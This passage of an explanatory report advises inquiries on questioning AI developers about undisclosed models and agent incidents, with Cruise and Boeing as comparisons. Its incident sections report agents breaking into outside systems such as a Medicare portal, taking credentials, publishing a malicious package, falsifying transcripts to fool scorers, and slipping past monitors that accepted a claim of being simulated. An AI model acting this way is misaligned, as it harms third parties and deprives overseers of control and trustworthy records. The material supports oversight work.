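> **Definitions:** "The company" includes its subsidiaries, and any contractors and outside evaluators whose records it can obtain. "Model" means any checkpoint, copy or derivative, under any name. "Use" means running a model for any purpose, including training, testing and staff work. "Disclosing" means publishing a document that identifies that particular model and describes its abilities and safeguards. "Incident" means any occasion on which a model went beyond the access its task allowed, whether or not anyone noticed or harm followed.
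>
> **Questions:**
>
> 1. Complete one row of the table for each model, including models no longer in use.
> 2. For each incident, when did each team on the attached list first see evidence of it, and whom did that team tell?
> 3. Whom did the company consult, and which records did it search, to complete the table?
> 4. Which teams, former staff, records and dates did it leave out, and why?
> 5. Which governments, if any, has the company told about these models in confidence, and when?
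>
> The company must correct any wrong or incomplete entry within 14 days of learning of the error. It must confirm every three months for a year that it has nothing further to correct.

In the invented case, the first row might read:

| Model | First internal use | Number of users | Access to the internet | Safeguards removed | Incidents | Responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research checkpoint A-7 | 2 March 2026 | 12 staff; up to 900 agents at once | None intended; logs contain outside connections | Refusal training, live monitoring | One found (university login, March); logs from April onwards not searched | Head of testing |

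The director cannot fill in this row alone. Researchers know which model A-7 came from, the staff who run the company's computers know when it first ran, the security team can see the outside connections, and the evaluation team knows which safeguards were off. If one of these groups doesn't respond, the row will have a visible gap that an investigator can ask about.

The staff column can make a model look less widely used than it is, because a few people can run many agents. According to Casar's summary of the outside investigation, roughly 1,200 agents coordinated during the Hugging Face incident. The internet column should give both the access the company intended and the access its logs record, since OpenAI's test environment was not supposed to have an open connection. A zero under "incidents" means little unless the company states whether anyone looked, and even then the search may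 have been poor. The responsible person should be someone who can explain the row, who may not be the most senior person available.

The table would contain secrets, such as the existence of models that competitors have not heard of. The company could use code names in the main reply and identify the models in a confidential annex.

### Narrow the detail and keep the coverage

The rewritten question requires a row for every model and checkpoint, and a large developer may run thousands of small experimental ones in a year. Listing them all would take months and make the few models that matter hard to find, so the company's lawyers would reasonably object.

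The letter that fifteen state attorneys general sent to OpenAI in August, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), is worded very broadly. It lists 11 categories of records, each beginning "All materials relating in any way to". The last covers all materials about any employee with knowledge of the other ten subjects, which on a literal reading includes payroll records and holiday requests. This is tolerable because the attorneys general were asking OpenAI to keep records, and keeping too many takes little effort. An inquiry that used the same wording to demand copies could expect months of argument and then far more documents than its staff could read, and a company can hide an answer among them without withholding anything.

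Long lists of questions create a milder version of the problem, because a company can answer the easy ones and look cooperative. The House members also mixed requests for facts with requests for promises. They asked OpenAI to commit to guardrails that would guarantee no recurrence, which no engineer could honestly do. Such demands belong in a separate letter, where they won't distract from the questions somebody at the company can answer.

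Limiting a question to senior leaders, or to "material" or "significant" incidents, would make it shorter. At OpenAI, it would also have excluded the early warnings of May and June, which are the most important information for the inquiry.

It is safer to ask about every team and every model, but in less detail for most of them. In the worked example, the company could give a total for all its undisclosed models and complete full rows only for those that could use tools or connect to a network, or that ran with safeguards off. It could group checkpoints that had the same access and safeguards, as long as it lists them somewhere. For incidents, it could describe every case in which a model touched somebody else's system or interfered with monitoring, and count the rest. The inquiry would then choose fifty of the rest at random and ask for their full records. If several turn out to be serious,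 the company has sorted the incidents badly and should sort them again.

The questions can also cover a shorter period, as long as it starts well before the first known sign of trouble. OpenAI's own review goes back to November 2025, so the company could hardly call that start date unreasonable.

Staggered deadlines also help. The House members allowed two weeks, which was ample for some of their questions but far too short for others. An inquiry might instead ask for the list of teams and models within a week and the completed table within a month, then request documents only for the rows that raise doubts.

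The company may still object that the table is too much work. That objection is worth considering if the records are scattered or there are many models. It is weak for models that run with their safeguards off, because being unable to list those models is itself a safety problem. If the company proposes narrower wording, the inquiry should ask for an example of an event that the original wording covers and the new wording does not.

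## Test the answer "we have looked and found nothing"

An inquiry can put a well-drafted question to every team and still get a wrong answer, because there are things a company could find out that no employee knows. In October 2026 an Anthropic witness told an Australian inquiry that the company knew of no unauthorised access to Australian government systems, adding "and we have looked". That answer is better than a bare no, but its value depends on how well the company looked.

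### Why the company has to search

Each time an AI agent runs, it leaves a transcript of its instructions, its written reasoning, the commands it gave and the results. A large developer holds hundreds of millions of these transcripts, and nobody reads most of them. A company will probably learn of an incident like the hypothetical agent's login to a university only through a retrospective log review, a search of stored records for misconduct that nobody noticed at the time.

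OpenAI said in autumn 2026 that it was reviewing around 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes) on about 7,000 dedicated GPUs, the chips that run AI models, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). That is about $3 per chip per hour, roughly the price of renting one, so AI models were probably doing nearly all the reading. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) adds that the company expected the review to take months.

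OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties by 26 September and more than 100 organisations by 2 October. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* explains that the company began with cases in which its models might have bypassed security controls, disrupted a service or harmed a website. An early count may therefore leave out many milder cases.

The company's public list of individual cases grew too. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported additions on 16 September, and a month later *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) counted 19 cases, most of them from May or June. In one case, OpenAI discovered in September that on 26 June a model had found a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it and used it to make a payment.

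A log review does not replace asking the staff. According to Nolan (2026), some OpenAI employees had known for weeks that the company's agents were writing to a German wiki, but OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

### What Anthropic's first search missed

Anthropic began its own review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have accessed the internet. By 24 July it had identified three incidents. In the most damaging, Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the test's fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran.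 In the third, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had realised that the test machines could reach the internet. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

The count of three was soon out of date. In a later assessment, Anthropic explains that it had relied on an AI-driven search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering records for METR, and found a fourth incident that had gone unnoticed since January.

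Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others "of similar or worse severity".

This is far better evidence than the July review, but finding four known incidents is a small test of a search. A search that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about one time in 16, and Anthropic's staff already knew what these four looked like. The wording about severity also doesn't rule out milder cases.

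A company that searches hard for incidents can look worse than a rival that has not searched. *When AI crosses the line*, a commentary on the July report, points out that the number of disclosed incidents depends partly on whether anyone has done a review capable of finding them. Before comparing Anthropic's four incidents with another developer's zero, an inquiry should ask how many transcripts the other developer searched.

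### How many incidents a search can leave behind

Recall is the share of the real incidents in a body of records that a search finds. If a search with recall r finds k incidents, the records probably contain about k/r, so the search missed about k(1 − r)/r. A company that finds 40 incidents at 80% recall should expect to have missed 10. At 50% recall it should expect to have missed 40, and at 20% recall, 160. These are averages, and at 80% recall the number missed could easily be 5 or 15.

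Recall depends on both which records the company searches and how well it reads them. If those records contain 90% of the incidents and the company recognises 90% of those, its recall is 81%. Anthropic missed the January incident because its July search did not cover the relevant transcripts.

When a search finds nothing, the formula gives zero, however poor the search was. The inquiry then needs to know how many incidents there could be before the search would probably have found at least one.

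Suppose a company checks n runs chosen at random, and a fraction p of all its runs contain an incident. The chance that any one check reveals an incident is p × r. The chance that all n checks reveal nothing is (1 − pr)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−npr). This falls to 5% when npr is about 3, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is:

p ≈ 3/(n × r)

If the true rate were above this limit, the company would have had more than a 95% chance of finding at least one incident.

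For example, a company with a billion runs checks 10 million of them at 80% recall and finds nothing. The upper limit on the incident rate is 3/(10,000,000 × 0.8), or 375 in a billion, so the result is compatible with anything from no incidents to about 375.

Searching every run gives a much stronger result. At the same 80% recall, the company would have a 20% chance of missing a single incident but only a 4% chance of missing both if there were two, assuming the misses are independent. If it found nothing, it could say with more than 95% confidence that there was at most one incident. An inquiry should find out whether the company searched every run or only a sample.

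### Where the arithmetic breaks down

A random sample will probably miss a very rare event. If something happened in one of a billion runs, a random sample of 10 million has a 1% chance of including it. It is better to search every run in which a serious incident was possible and sample the rest. The company should use network records to identify the runs to search in full, because a test's designers may be wrong about what the agents could reach, as Anthropic and Irregular were.

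Bad runs can also cluster, because one faulty test can produce many of them. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs. The upper limit counts runs, so 375 bad runs could come from 375 separate incidents or from one. The limit also assumes that the company picked each run separately. If it pulled 1,000 batches of 10,000 runs, it checked 10 million runs but has closer to 1,000 independent samples. By the same formula, about 375 of the 100,000 batches in the full billion runs could be affected, each with thousands of bad runs.

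Recall is hard to measure because the company can't count incidents it doesn't know about. An outsider can estimate it by planting realistic fake incidents in a copy of the logs without telling the search team where they are. If the team finds 160 out of 200, its recall is 80%. But it may have found all 100 of the obvious ones and only 60 of 100 disguised ones. The chance of missing two disguised incidents would then be 16%, four times the earlier figure. The test also can't cover kinds of incident that nobody has imagined. In early July, OpenAI's incident leaders are unlikely to have thought of planting a message board in a software store.

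None of these calculations covers records that no longer exist, such as the message board that OpenAI wiped when it rebuilt Artifactory. Outside researchers reconstructed deleted agent posts on the German wiki from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), but a company's internal logs seldom have a public copy.

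### When the records or the search tools mislead

Agents may alter the records being searched. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR and found small falsified entries in roughly 7% of them. The agents had worked out how to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one trial, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". In the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, with no sign that they were trying to fool people, but a human investigator would read the same false entry. The researchers noticed only obvious trials and could not rule out having missed subtler falsifications.

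The three people investigating had too much material to read, so they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". Their automated check found falsified entries in 96 transcripts but missed several cases they already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. The results also depended heavily on the criteria. Under a strict definition, at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, while some earlier, looser estimates were around 50%. The check ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and a model could plausibly share blind spots with copies of itself.

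Anthropic found a similar weakness when it tested whether its new monitors would have caught its incidents. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught them, but some monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the booby-trapped package, because they treated the model's repeated statement that it was in a simulation as true. Anthropic considers that incident the most worrying of those it has studied in depth, so a monitor could have good average recall and still miss the most important case.

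Automated graders, AI models that score other models' work, do a related job and have made related mistakes. In one of OpenAI's cases, a model got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Forlini reports that the grader marked some of the responses incorrect and others correct. On 6 October another grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found in an evaluation.

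Companies still have to use AI for this work, since no human team could read 481 million transcripts. They can make the search more reliable by running it twice with different models, ideally from different developers, and giving one model only the agents' actions, without their reasoning. They can also compare transcripts with network records kept where the agents cannot reach them, and have people read a random selection of the runs that the search cleared.

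A second search also helps to estimate recall. Suppose the first search finds 40 incidents and the second finds 30, of which 24 are also on the first list. The first search found 24 of those 30, which suggests a recall of 80% and a total of about 50 incidents. Together the two searches found 46, so about four remain unfound. If both models miss incidents for the same reason, though, the real number will be higher.

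### What to demand with a negative answer

When a company says it has looked and found nothing, a regulator should also ask it for at least six things. The example answers below come from an invented developer with a billion agent runs.

| Item | Example of a usable answer |
|---|---|
| Records covered | "960 million of our 1 billion runs, from training, testing and staff use, with their network records" |
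| Period | "1 November 2025 to 31 August 2026" |
| Method | "Software flagged every run with an outside connection. Two AI models reviewed those runs, and staff read 2,000 that both models had cleared." |
| Measured recall | "An outside firm planted 200 incidents. We found all 100 obvious ones and 60 of the 100 disguised ones." |
| Exclusions | "40 million runs whose logs we had deleted, all contractors' systems, and cases in which an agent only read public web pages" |
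| Date of the next update | "30 November 2026, or within 14 days of finding an incident, whichever is sooner" |

Companies may worry that an honest recall figure will make them look careless beside a competitor that says only that it looked. The regulator can reduce this worry by asking every developer for the same six items and treating recall as unknown if it wasn't measured, however large the search. Details of the method that could help an agent or an attacker avoid detection can go in a confidential annex. If the search is still running when the answer is due, the company should report what it has covered so far and give a date for the rest.

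## Recognise an answer that leaves out what other teams know: Cruise and Boeing

A log search is for finding events that no employee noticed. At the self-driving car company Cruise and the aircraft maker Boeing, employees had noticed the important facts and discussed them in chat messages, but those facts did not reach the officials who needed them. Detailed records of both failures are public, so an inquirer can see who knew, who spoke and where the information stopped being passed on.

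### Cruise's briefings after the San Francisco collision

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car also hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what staff had told the authorities. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Cruise filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024).

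Many people at Cruise soon knew about the dragging. That night a contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood. At 3:45 am Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, posted in the crisis chat channel that the car had stopped and then driven forward "another 1-2 car lengths", in the wording of Luu's detailed notes on the report. The channel had 77 members at the time. Staff discussed the dragging again at meetings at 6:00 and 6:45. In total, 109 people attended the two meetings, along with others in five conference rooms. From 6:28 staff also had a 45-second video showing the dragging.

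Cruise then briefed five sets of officials on 3 October.

| Officials | Who spoke for Cruise | What the speakers knew | What the officials learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 10:05 am | Wood and Prashanthi Raman, a government affairs vice-president | Wood knew of the dragging; Raman said she did not | They saw the video over a poor connection and did not ask about the dragging |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, 10:30 am | Six staff, including Wood and deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick | They had discussed the dragging that morning | The video failed before the car moved again |
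| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and highway patrol, 11:30 am | Eight staff, including Wood, Fenrick, Raman and chief legal officer Jeff Bleich | Wood and Fenrick knew; Bleich said he did not | The DMV says the video ended when the car first stopped |
| Public Utilities Commission, about 12:30 pm, by telephone | Jose Alvarado, a government affairs manager | He used approved talking points that left out the dragging | Nothing about the dragging; the two sides dispute whether he offered the video |
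| City transport, police and fire departments, 3:30 pm | Wood and three colleagues | Two of the four had never seen the full video | They saw the dragging, asked about it and got a straight answer |

Raman was on the attendance list for the 6:00 meeting, yet she said she first noticed the car's second movement while watching the video with the mayor's adviser. Her account is plausible for someone on a crowded call after a night of crisis messages, so an investigator can't treat an attendance list as proof of what each person on it knew.

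### Why staff relied on a video

Cruise usually showed regulators a video of an incident and waited for questions, an approach several employees described as letting the video "speak for itself". Before the NHTSA briefing, Fenrick called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The team prepared an answer in case anyone asked about it, but nobody planned to raise it first.

Wood showed the video from his home computer, and his internet connection kept failing. At least two people who were there recalled that he also paused it after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. One of Cruise's lawyers told a colleague afterwards that the video had cut out before the car moved again, and that he expected questions once NHTSA had the full copy. Cruise sent it that afternoon, but nobody rang to explain what the officials had missed.

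In an email before the briefing, NHTSA had asked for details of how the car moved before the incident "and following impact". After the briefing, Cruise's staff marked the question about the second movement "[Not discussed]" in their notes. NHTSA officials could have seen the same gap if they had checked the briefing against their email.

At the afternoon briefing for the city departments, Wood again played the video and waited, but this time the connection worked. An official asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. They might well have told the DMV the same that morning if it had asked. Some staff seem to have been glad it didn't, since one interviewee recalled hearing that a colleague had said "we dodged a bullet". That account is second-hand, though another employee remembered something similar.

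### How the written reports went wrong

NHTSA also requires written reports, which must describe events before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the first one to a paralegal, who said he did not know about the dragging. He sent a draft to two lawyers who had attended the NHTSA briefing and to a communications director. They edited the wording, for example changing "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian", but did not discuss adding the dragging.

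A second report was due after ten days. The paralegal asked three colleagues whether there were any updates on the incident and, "in particular, any status on the ped?" One replied, "Unfortunately no." He meant that he had no news of the woman's medical condition, but the paralegal took it as an answer to both questions. The paralegal checked the incident database, found nothing new and reported to NHTSA that there were no updates. By then, a magazine had published a local politician's account of the dragging.

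Cruise finally described it in the third report, in November, after General Motors pressed the company and Bleich asked for a complete account.

### What Quinn Emanuel blamed, and what Cruise admitted

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, weak coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to them. No one person was in charge of telling the authorities everything. Senior executives were busy correcting news reports that blamed their car for the original collision, and left the briefings to teams that prepared separately.

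Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had set out to mislead regulators. The firm thought it implausible that Cruise would send the video to NHTSA while trying to hide it from the DMV. That is reasonable, but the firm was working for the companies and did not interview the regulators, who disputed parts of Cruise's account.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, after another agency told it about the second movement. Cruise then recalled 950 driving systems. It later paid $112,500 to settle with the state utilities commission, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. NHTSA fined it $1.5 million in September 2024 for the incomplete reports, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report after last year’s pedestrian* (2024).

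In November 2024 Cruise also admitted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* reports that the terms included a $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its promises.

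This admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion. When Cruise released the firm's report, it said the finding was about the spoken briefings, whereas the charge concerned a written report. Prosecutors also had ten more months to investigate. Even so, their announcement does not identify any employee who intended to obstruct anyone, and the paralegal who drafted that written report said he had not known the crucial fact.

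### Boeing's two teams and the FAA's two groups

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as a more fuel-efficient version of an older airliner. The MAX's larger engines could make the nose pitch up in a sharp, high-speed turn, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down automatically. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2021) gives the fullest account of what Boeing told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about this software, and Boeing accepted the agreement's statement of facts as true.

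One group at the FAA decided whether the aircraft was airworthy, and another, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much training pilots needed. Boeing had a different team dealing with each.

In June 2015, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX and other staff told the training group that MCAS could activate only in that sharp turn, which an ordinary passenger flight would not make. Boeing later expanded the software to work at nearly all flying speeds, including those around takeoff and landing. The company told the FAA's airworthiness group about the change, but nobody told the training group.

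In August 2016 the training group provisionally decided that pilots who already flew the older 737 needed only a computer-based course, which they could finish on a tablet in a few hours. Boeing badly wanted this result because simulator training would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines.

On 15 November 2016, the chief technical pilot noticed MCAS operating at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a fellow pilot, "so I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because "no one told us that was the case".

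Until that day the two pilots had apparently believed what they told the FAA, though it was out of date. Now they had reason to correct it, and a senior engineer soon confirmed the change. According to the agreed facts, the chief pilot instead concealed the change from an FAA employee who asked about the simulator session. A week after the session he proposed deleting MCAS from the FAA's training report, saying "we agreed" to leave it out. He asked again in January 2017. The FAA published the report that July without mentioning MCAS, so the airlines' manuals left it out too.

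The FAA's training group learned how widely MCAS could operate only after a MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Boeing looked into what its pilots had told the FAA, but it let one of the people who knew about the omission shape its explanation. This was the second pilot, who had since become chief. He said he had not known about the expansion, did not disclose the 2016 chat, and caused Boeing to tell the FAA that the two sides had agreed to remove MCAS from the report.

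An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, and the United States grounded the aircraft three days later.

### The settlement and the acquittal

In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay just over $2.5 billion, including $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal penalty was $243.6 million, the amount Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. Prosecutors did not require an outside monitor, partly because other Boeing staff had told the FAA's airworthiness group about the change. They counted the division between teams in Boeing's favour, although it had also helped keep the training group from learning about the change.

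Prosecutors then charged Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot. He was the only Boeing employee to face criminal charges, according to Flying. A jury acquitted him of four counts of wire fraud on 23 March 2022, as the U.S. Department of Justice now notes in *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. The jurors deliberated for less than two hours according to CBS News, or less than one according to Courthouse News. Forkner's lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the software changes, and that he was a scapegoat for officials at Boeing and the FAA. AVweb's *Pilot Acquitted In MAX Case* suggests that the jury accepted that engineers had kept him uninformed.

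Juries don't explain their verdicts, so this one doesn't settle whether Forkner deceived anyone. Boeing had already agreed that its two pilots deliberately deceived the FAA, but Forkner never signed that agreement and could contest it. His chat message was the best evidence against him because it shows he recognised that the FAA had the wrong information, but it also helped him because it shows that nobody had told him earlier.

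To convict an individual, prosecutors must prove that that person had a guilty state of mind. The engineers who expanded MCAS knew the most about it, but Forkner dealt with the training group. When knowledge is divided like this, a defendant can point to colleagues who knew more, and those colleagues can say that talking to the regulator was someone else's job. Courts disagree about whether prosecutors can combine different employees' knowledge to convict the company.

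An inquiry should therefore establish what the company told officials and what its staff knew at the time before it looks for someone to blame. At Boeing, emails and chats could prove both. A committee that had to identify one guilty person before it could make any findings might have made none.

The case against Boeing itself lasted much longer. In May 2024 prosecutors decided that the company had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run a proper compliance programme (U.S. Department of Justice, *United States v. Boeing Company*). In a later agreement, the department said Boeing had not sufficiently connected its ethics programme with its safety and quality programmes.

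In July 2024, Boeing agreed to a guilty plea that would have required it to spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, according to Fortune's *Boeing pleads guilty to fraud in fatal 737 Max crashes* (2024). Victims' families objected, and in their *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (2024) they called the version agreed by Boeing and the government "limited" and offered the court a longer one. The plea did not go through, and by May 2025 prosecutors were preparing a deal that would let Boeing avoid prosecution. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal had opposed any such deal, OPB (2025) reported. A judge disagreed with the government's request to dismiss the case but granted it that November, according to Wicho's *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio* (2025). Civil claims continue, and in August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to one victim's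 family, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

### Warning signs that an inquirer can see

An official at these briefings could not see Cruise's chat channel or Boeing's simulator. But there were signs, visible from outside the company, that the speaker might not be giving a company-wide answer.

| Warning sign | How it appeared | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
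| Only lawyers or public affairs staff briefed the speaker | Alvarado called the utilities commission with talking points from government affairs | "Which engineer or investigator briefed you, and when?" |
| Written and oral accounts differ, or neither matches the recordings | Cruise sent NHTSA a video that showed the dragging, then about an hour later a report that left it out | "Which account is complete, and who compared them?" |
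| The answer covers a shorter period than the question | NHTSA asked about movement after the impact, and Cruise's report left it out | "What happened next, until everything had stopped?" |
| The company offers a document in place of a statement | Cruise offered a video; OpenAI referred House members to a blog post and a conference talk | "Tell us in your own words what this shows." |
| Nobody will say who was consulted | Cruise reported "no updates" and Forkner wrote "we agreed", with no names | "Who checked this, and whom did they ask?" |
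| Another agency has heard more | The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency; the FAA's two groups had different descriptions of MCAS | "What have you told other officials that you haven't told us?" |

Each of these signs has innocent explanations. For example, lawyers prepare most witnesses, and a video can be better evidence than a description of it. An inquirer who treats every sign as proof of concealment will waste time and make honest companies more guarded. A single sign is a reason to ask the question beside it, and a refusal to answer is more informative than the sign.

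An answer can also be wrong without showing any of these signs. Cruise sent an engineer, Wood, to its briefings. He had been the first to tell his colleagues about the dragging, but he did not mention it to NHTSA or the DMV. At Boeing, an FAA employee asked the right pilot about the right simulator session, but according to the agreed facts, the pilot withheld the answer. The only remedy for a withheld answer is to ask somebody else, such as the engineer who had confirmed the change.

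### How far the comparison with AI developers holds

What employees know reaches a company's official answers in much the same way at an AI developer. OpenAI's responders recognised the agents' message board before the leaders of incident response knew it existed, much as Wood knew about the dragging before Cruise's chief legal officer did.

Luu argues that the conduct Quinn Emanuel condemned at Cruise is normal in technology companies, and that most large ones would probably have been less open. This is one commentator's judgement, but AI developers share more habits with software firms than with aircraft makers.

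In 2017, the FAA's training group was still relying on what Boeing had told it in 2015. Outdated descriptions are probably a worse problem in AI, because AI models change much faster than aircraft. Officials should therefore ask for the date and version that any safety description covers, and for the name of the person who will tell them when it changes.

The parallel with AI developers is weaker on secrecy, because Cruise had told more than 100 employees about the dragging. Its regulators still did not hear about it, because no one was responsible for making sure they did. An AI developer that relaxed its internal secrecy rules might therefore still give incomplete answers. If the facts are in unread logs, there may also be no employee who knows them, as Wood did, for investigators to question.

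Outsiders also had a much better chance of discovering Cruise's omission. The crash happened on a public street and involved an injured woman, bystanders, police and firefighters. Within two days, a local politician was describing the dragging to a reporter. When Claude got into other organisations' systems, the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Cruise and Boeing also needed official permission to operate their products, and the DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads three weeks after the briefing. An AI developer generally needs no permit to run a model internally, so a committee that receives an incomplete answer about such a model usually has no permit to suspend. It therefore has more reason to catch the omission before the witness leaves.

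## Judge answers given at a hearing: OpenAI before the Australian Parliament

On 6 October 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee heard from OpenAI and Anthropic witnesses in Sydney and had a chance to catch incomplete answers before the witnesses left. OpenAI's witness had to explain why one of the company's agents had broken into a government website for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and why the company had taken months to report it.

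The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, as Gibson reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The agent was supposed to use published figures. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which the agency Services Australia runs. It found a way to run commands on the server and took internal files. OpenAI says the agent did not reach any patient's records.

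### The 97 days before the public knew

The best record of what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them in a timeline. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, and Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) add some later contacts.

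| Date (Australian eastern time) | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 days after the breach |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for public tip-offs about security flaws | 29 days after the record |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's security staff find the email | Almost 36 hours after it arrived |
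| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles national cybersecurity | 5 days after the email |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and three other central bodies hear of it | 9 days after the email |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI, and officials get a technical briefing | 12 days after the email |
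| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public | 14 days after the email |

Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, as it still was in the United States when the agent got in.

For up to 54 of the 97 days, OpenAI's only evidence of the breach was probably in logs that nobody had examined. The security team found it during the company's review of old training and test runs. Until then, a spokesperson who had asked every team could sincerely have told Australia that nothing had happened. For the next 29 days, the security team could have corrected that answer. Both houses of parliament set up the committee on 20 August, during those 29 days (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026, *From patchwork to playbook*). Its members had no way of knowing that OpenAI already had a record of an intrusion into an Australian government system.

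### Knowledge was split inside the government too

OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", and Services Australia's staff handled it much as they might have handled a stranger's tip. They checked the inbox once a day. On 14 September, the agency's chief information security officer gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". Such a summary can easily leave out the alarming part of the email, that an AI agent had already used the flaw.

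If a journalist had asked Albanese on 17 September whether an AI agent had ever broken into a federal system, he could truthfully have said he knew of no case, although his government's security staff had confirmed the flaw two days earlier. The National Office of Cyber Security, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not know of one either.

Bot Mutiny reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI's security team had known about it since August, but it is not public whether anyone had told Altman before the meeting. An inquiry should ask him when he found out.

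OpenAI had offered a briefing in its email, but nobody accepted for 12 days. Gallagher said that until that briefing, the government had not been confident it knew what the agent had done. When Albanese announced the breach, he still assumed the agent had done its research for commercial reasons. Four days later, OpenAI explained that the research was an exercise to make the model better at finding and interpreting public information.

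This does not excuse OpenAI, which chose the inbox. But 14 of the 43 days between OpenAI's internal record and the public announcement passed after the email arrived, so a committee that questioned only OpenAI would learn little about that part of the delay.

### What OpenAI's email got wrong

In the 10 September email, OpenAI's security team wrote that its review had found "no evidence" that the model accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. In its public statement of 28 September, the company said that the model had retrieved credentials, among other things, from Services Australia. The team had also mentioned in the email one small test file that the model created on the server, while the later account was that it "wrote files".

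OpenAI most likely kept investigating and found more. The email's author may also have meant patients' or staff members' login details, while the statement covered passwords that one piece of software uses to reach another. Either way, the error mattered because somebody who obtains a credential may be able to use it again, and the email gave Services Australia no reason to replace any. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* suggested that the credentials might explain the government's alarm.

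There is also some doubt about how difficult it was for the agent to get in. The day after the announcement, Martin reported in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (2026) that code in archived copies of the portal directed visitors to an address that needed no login. At that point neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's logs. An open address could explain how the agent reached the server, but it doesn't account for the agent running commands there and reading internal files, which OpenAI has since admitted. Without the logs, outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI for most of the detail.

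### Who came to the hearing

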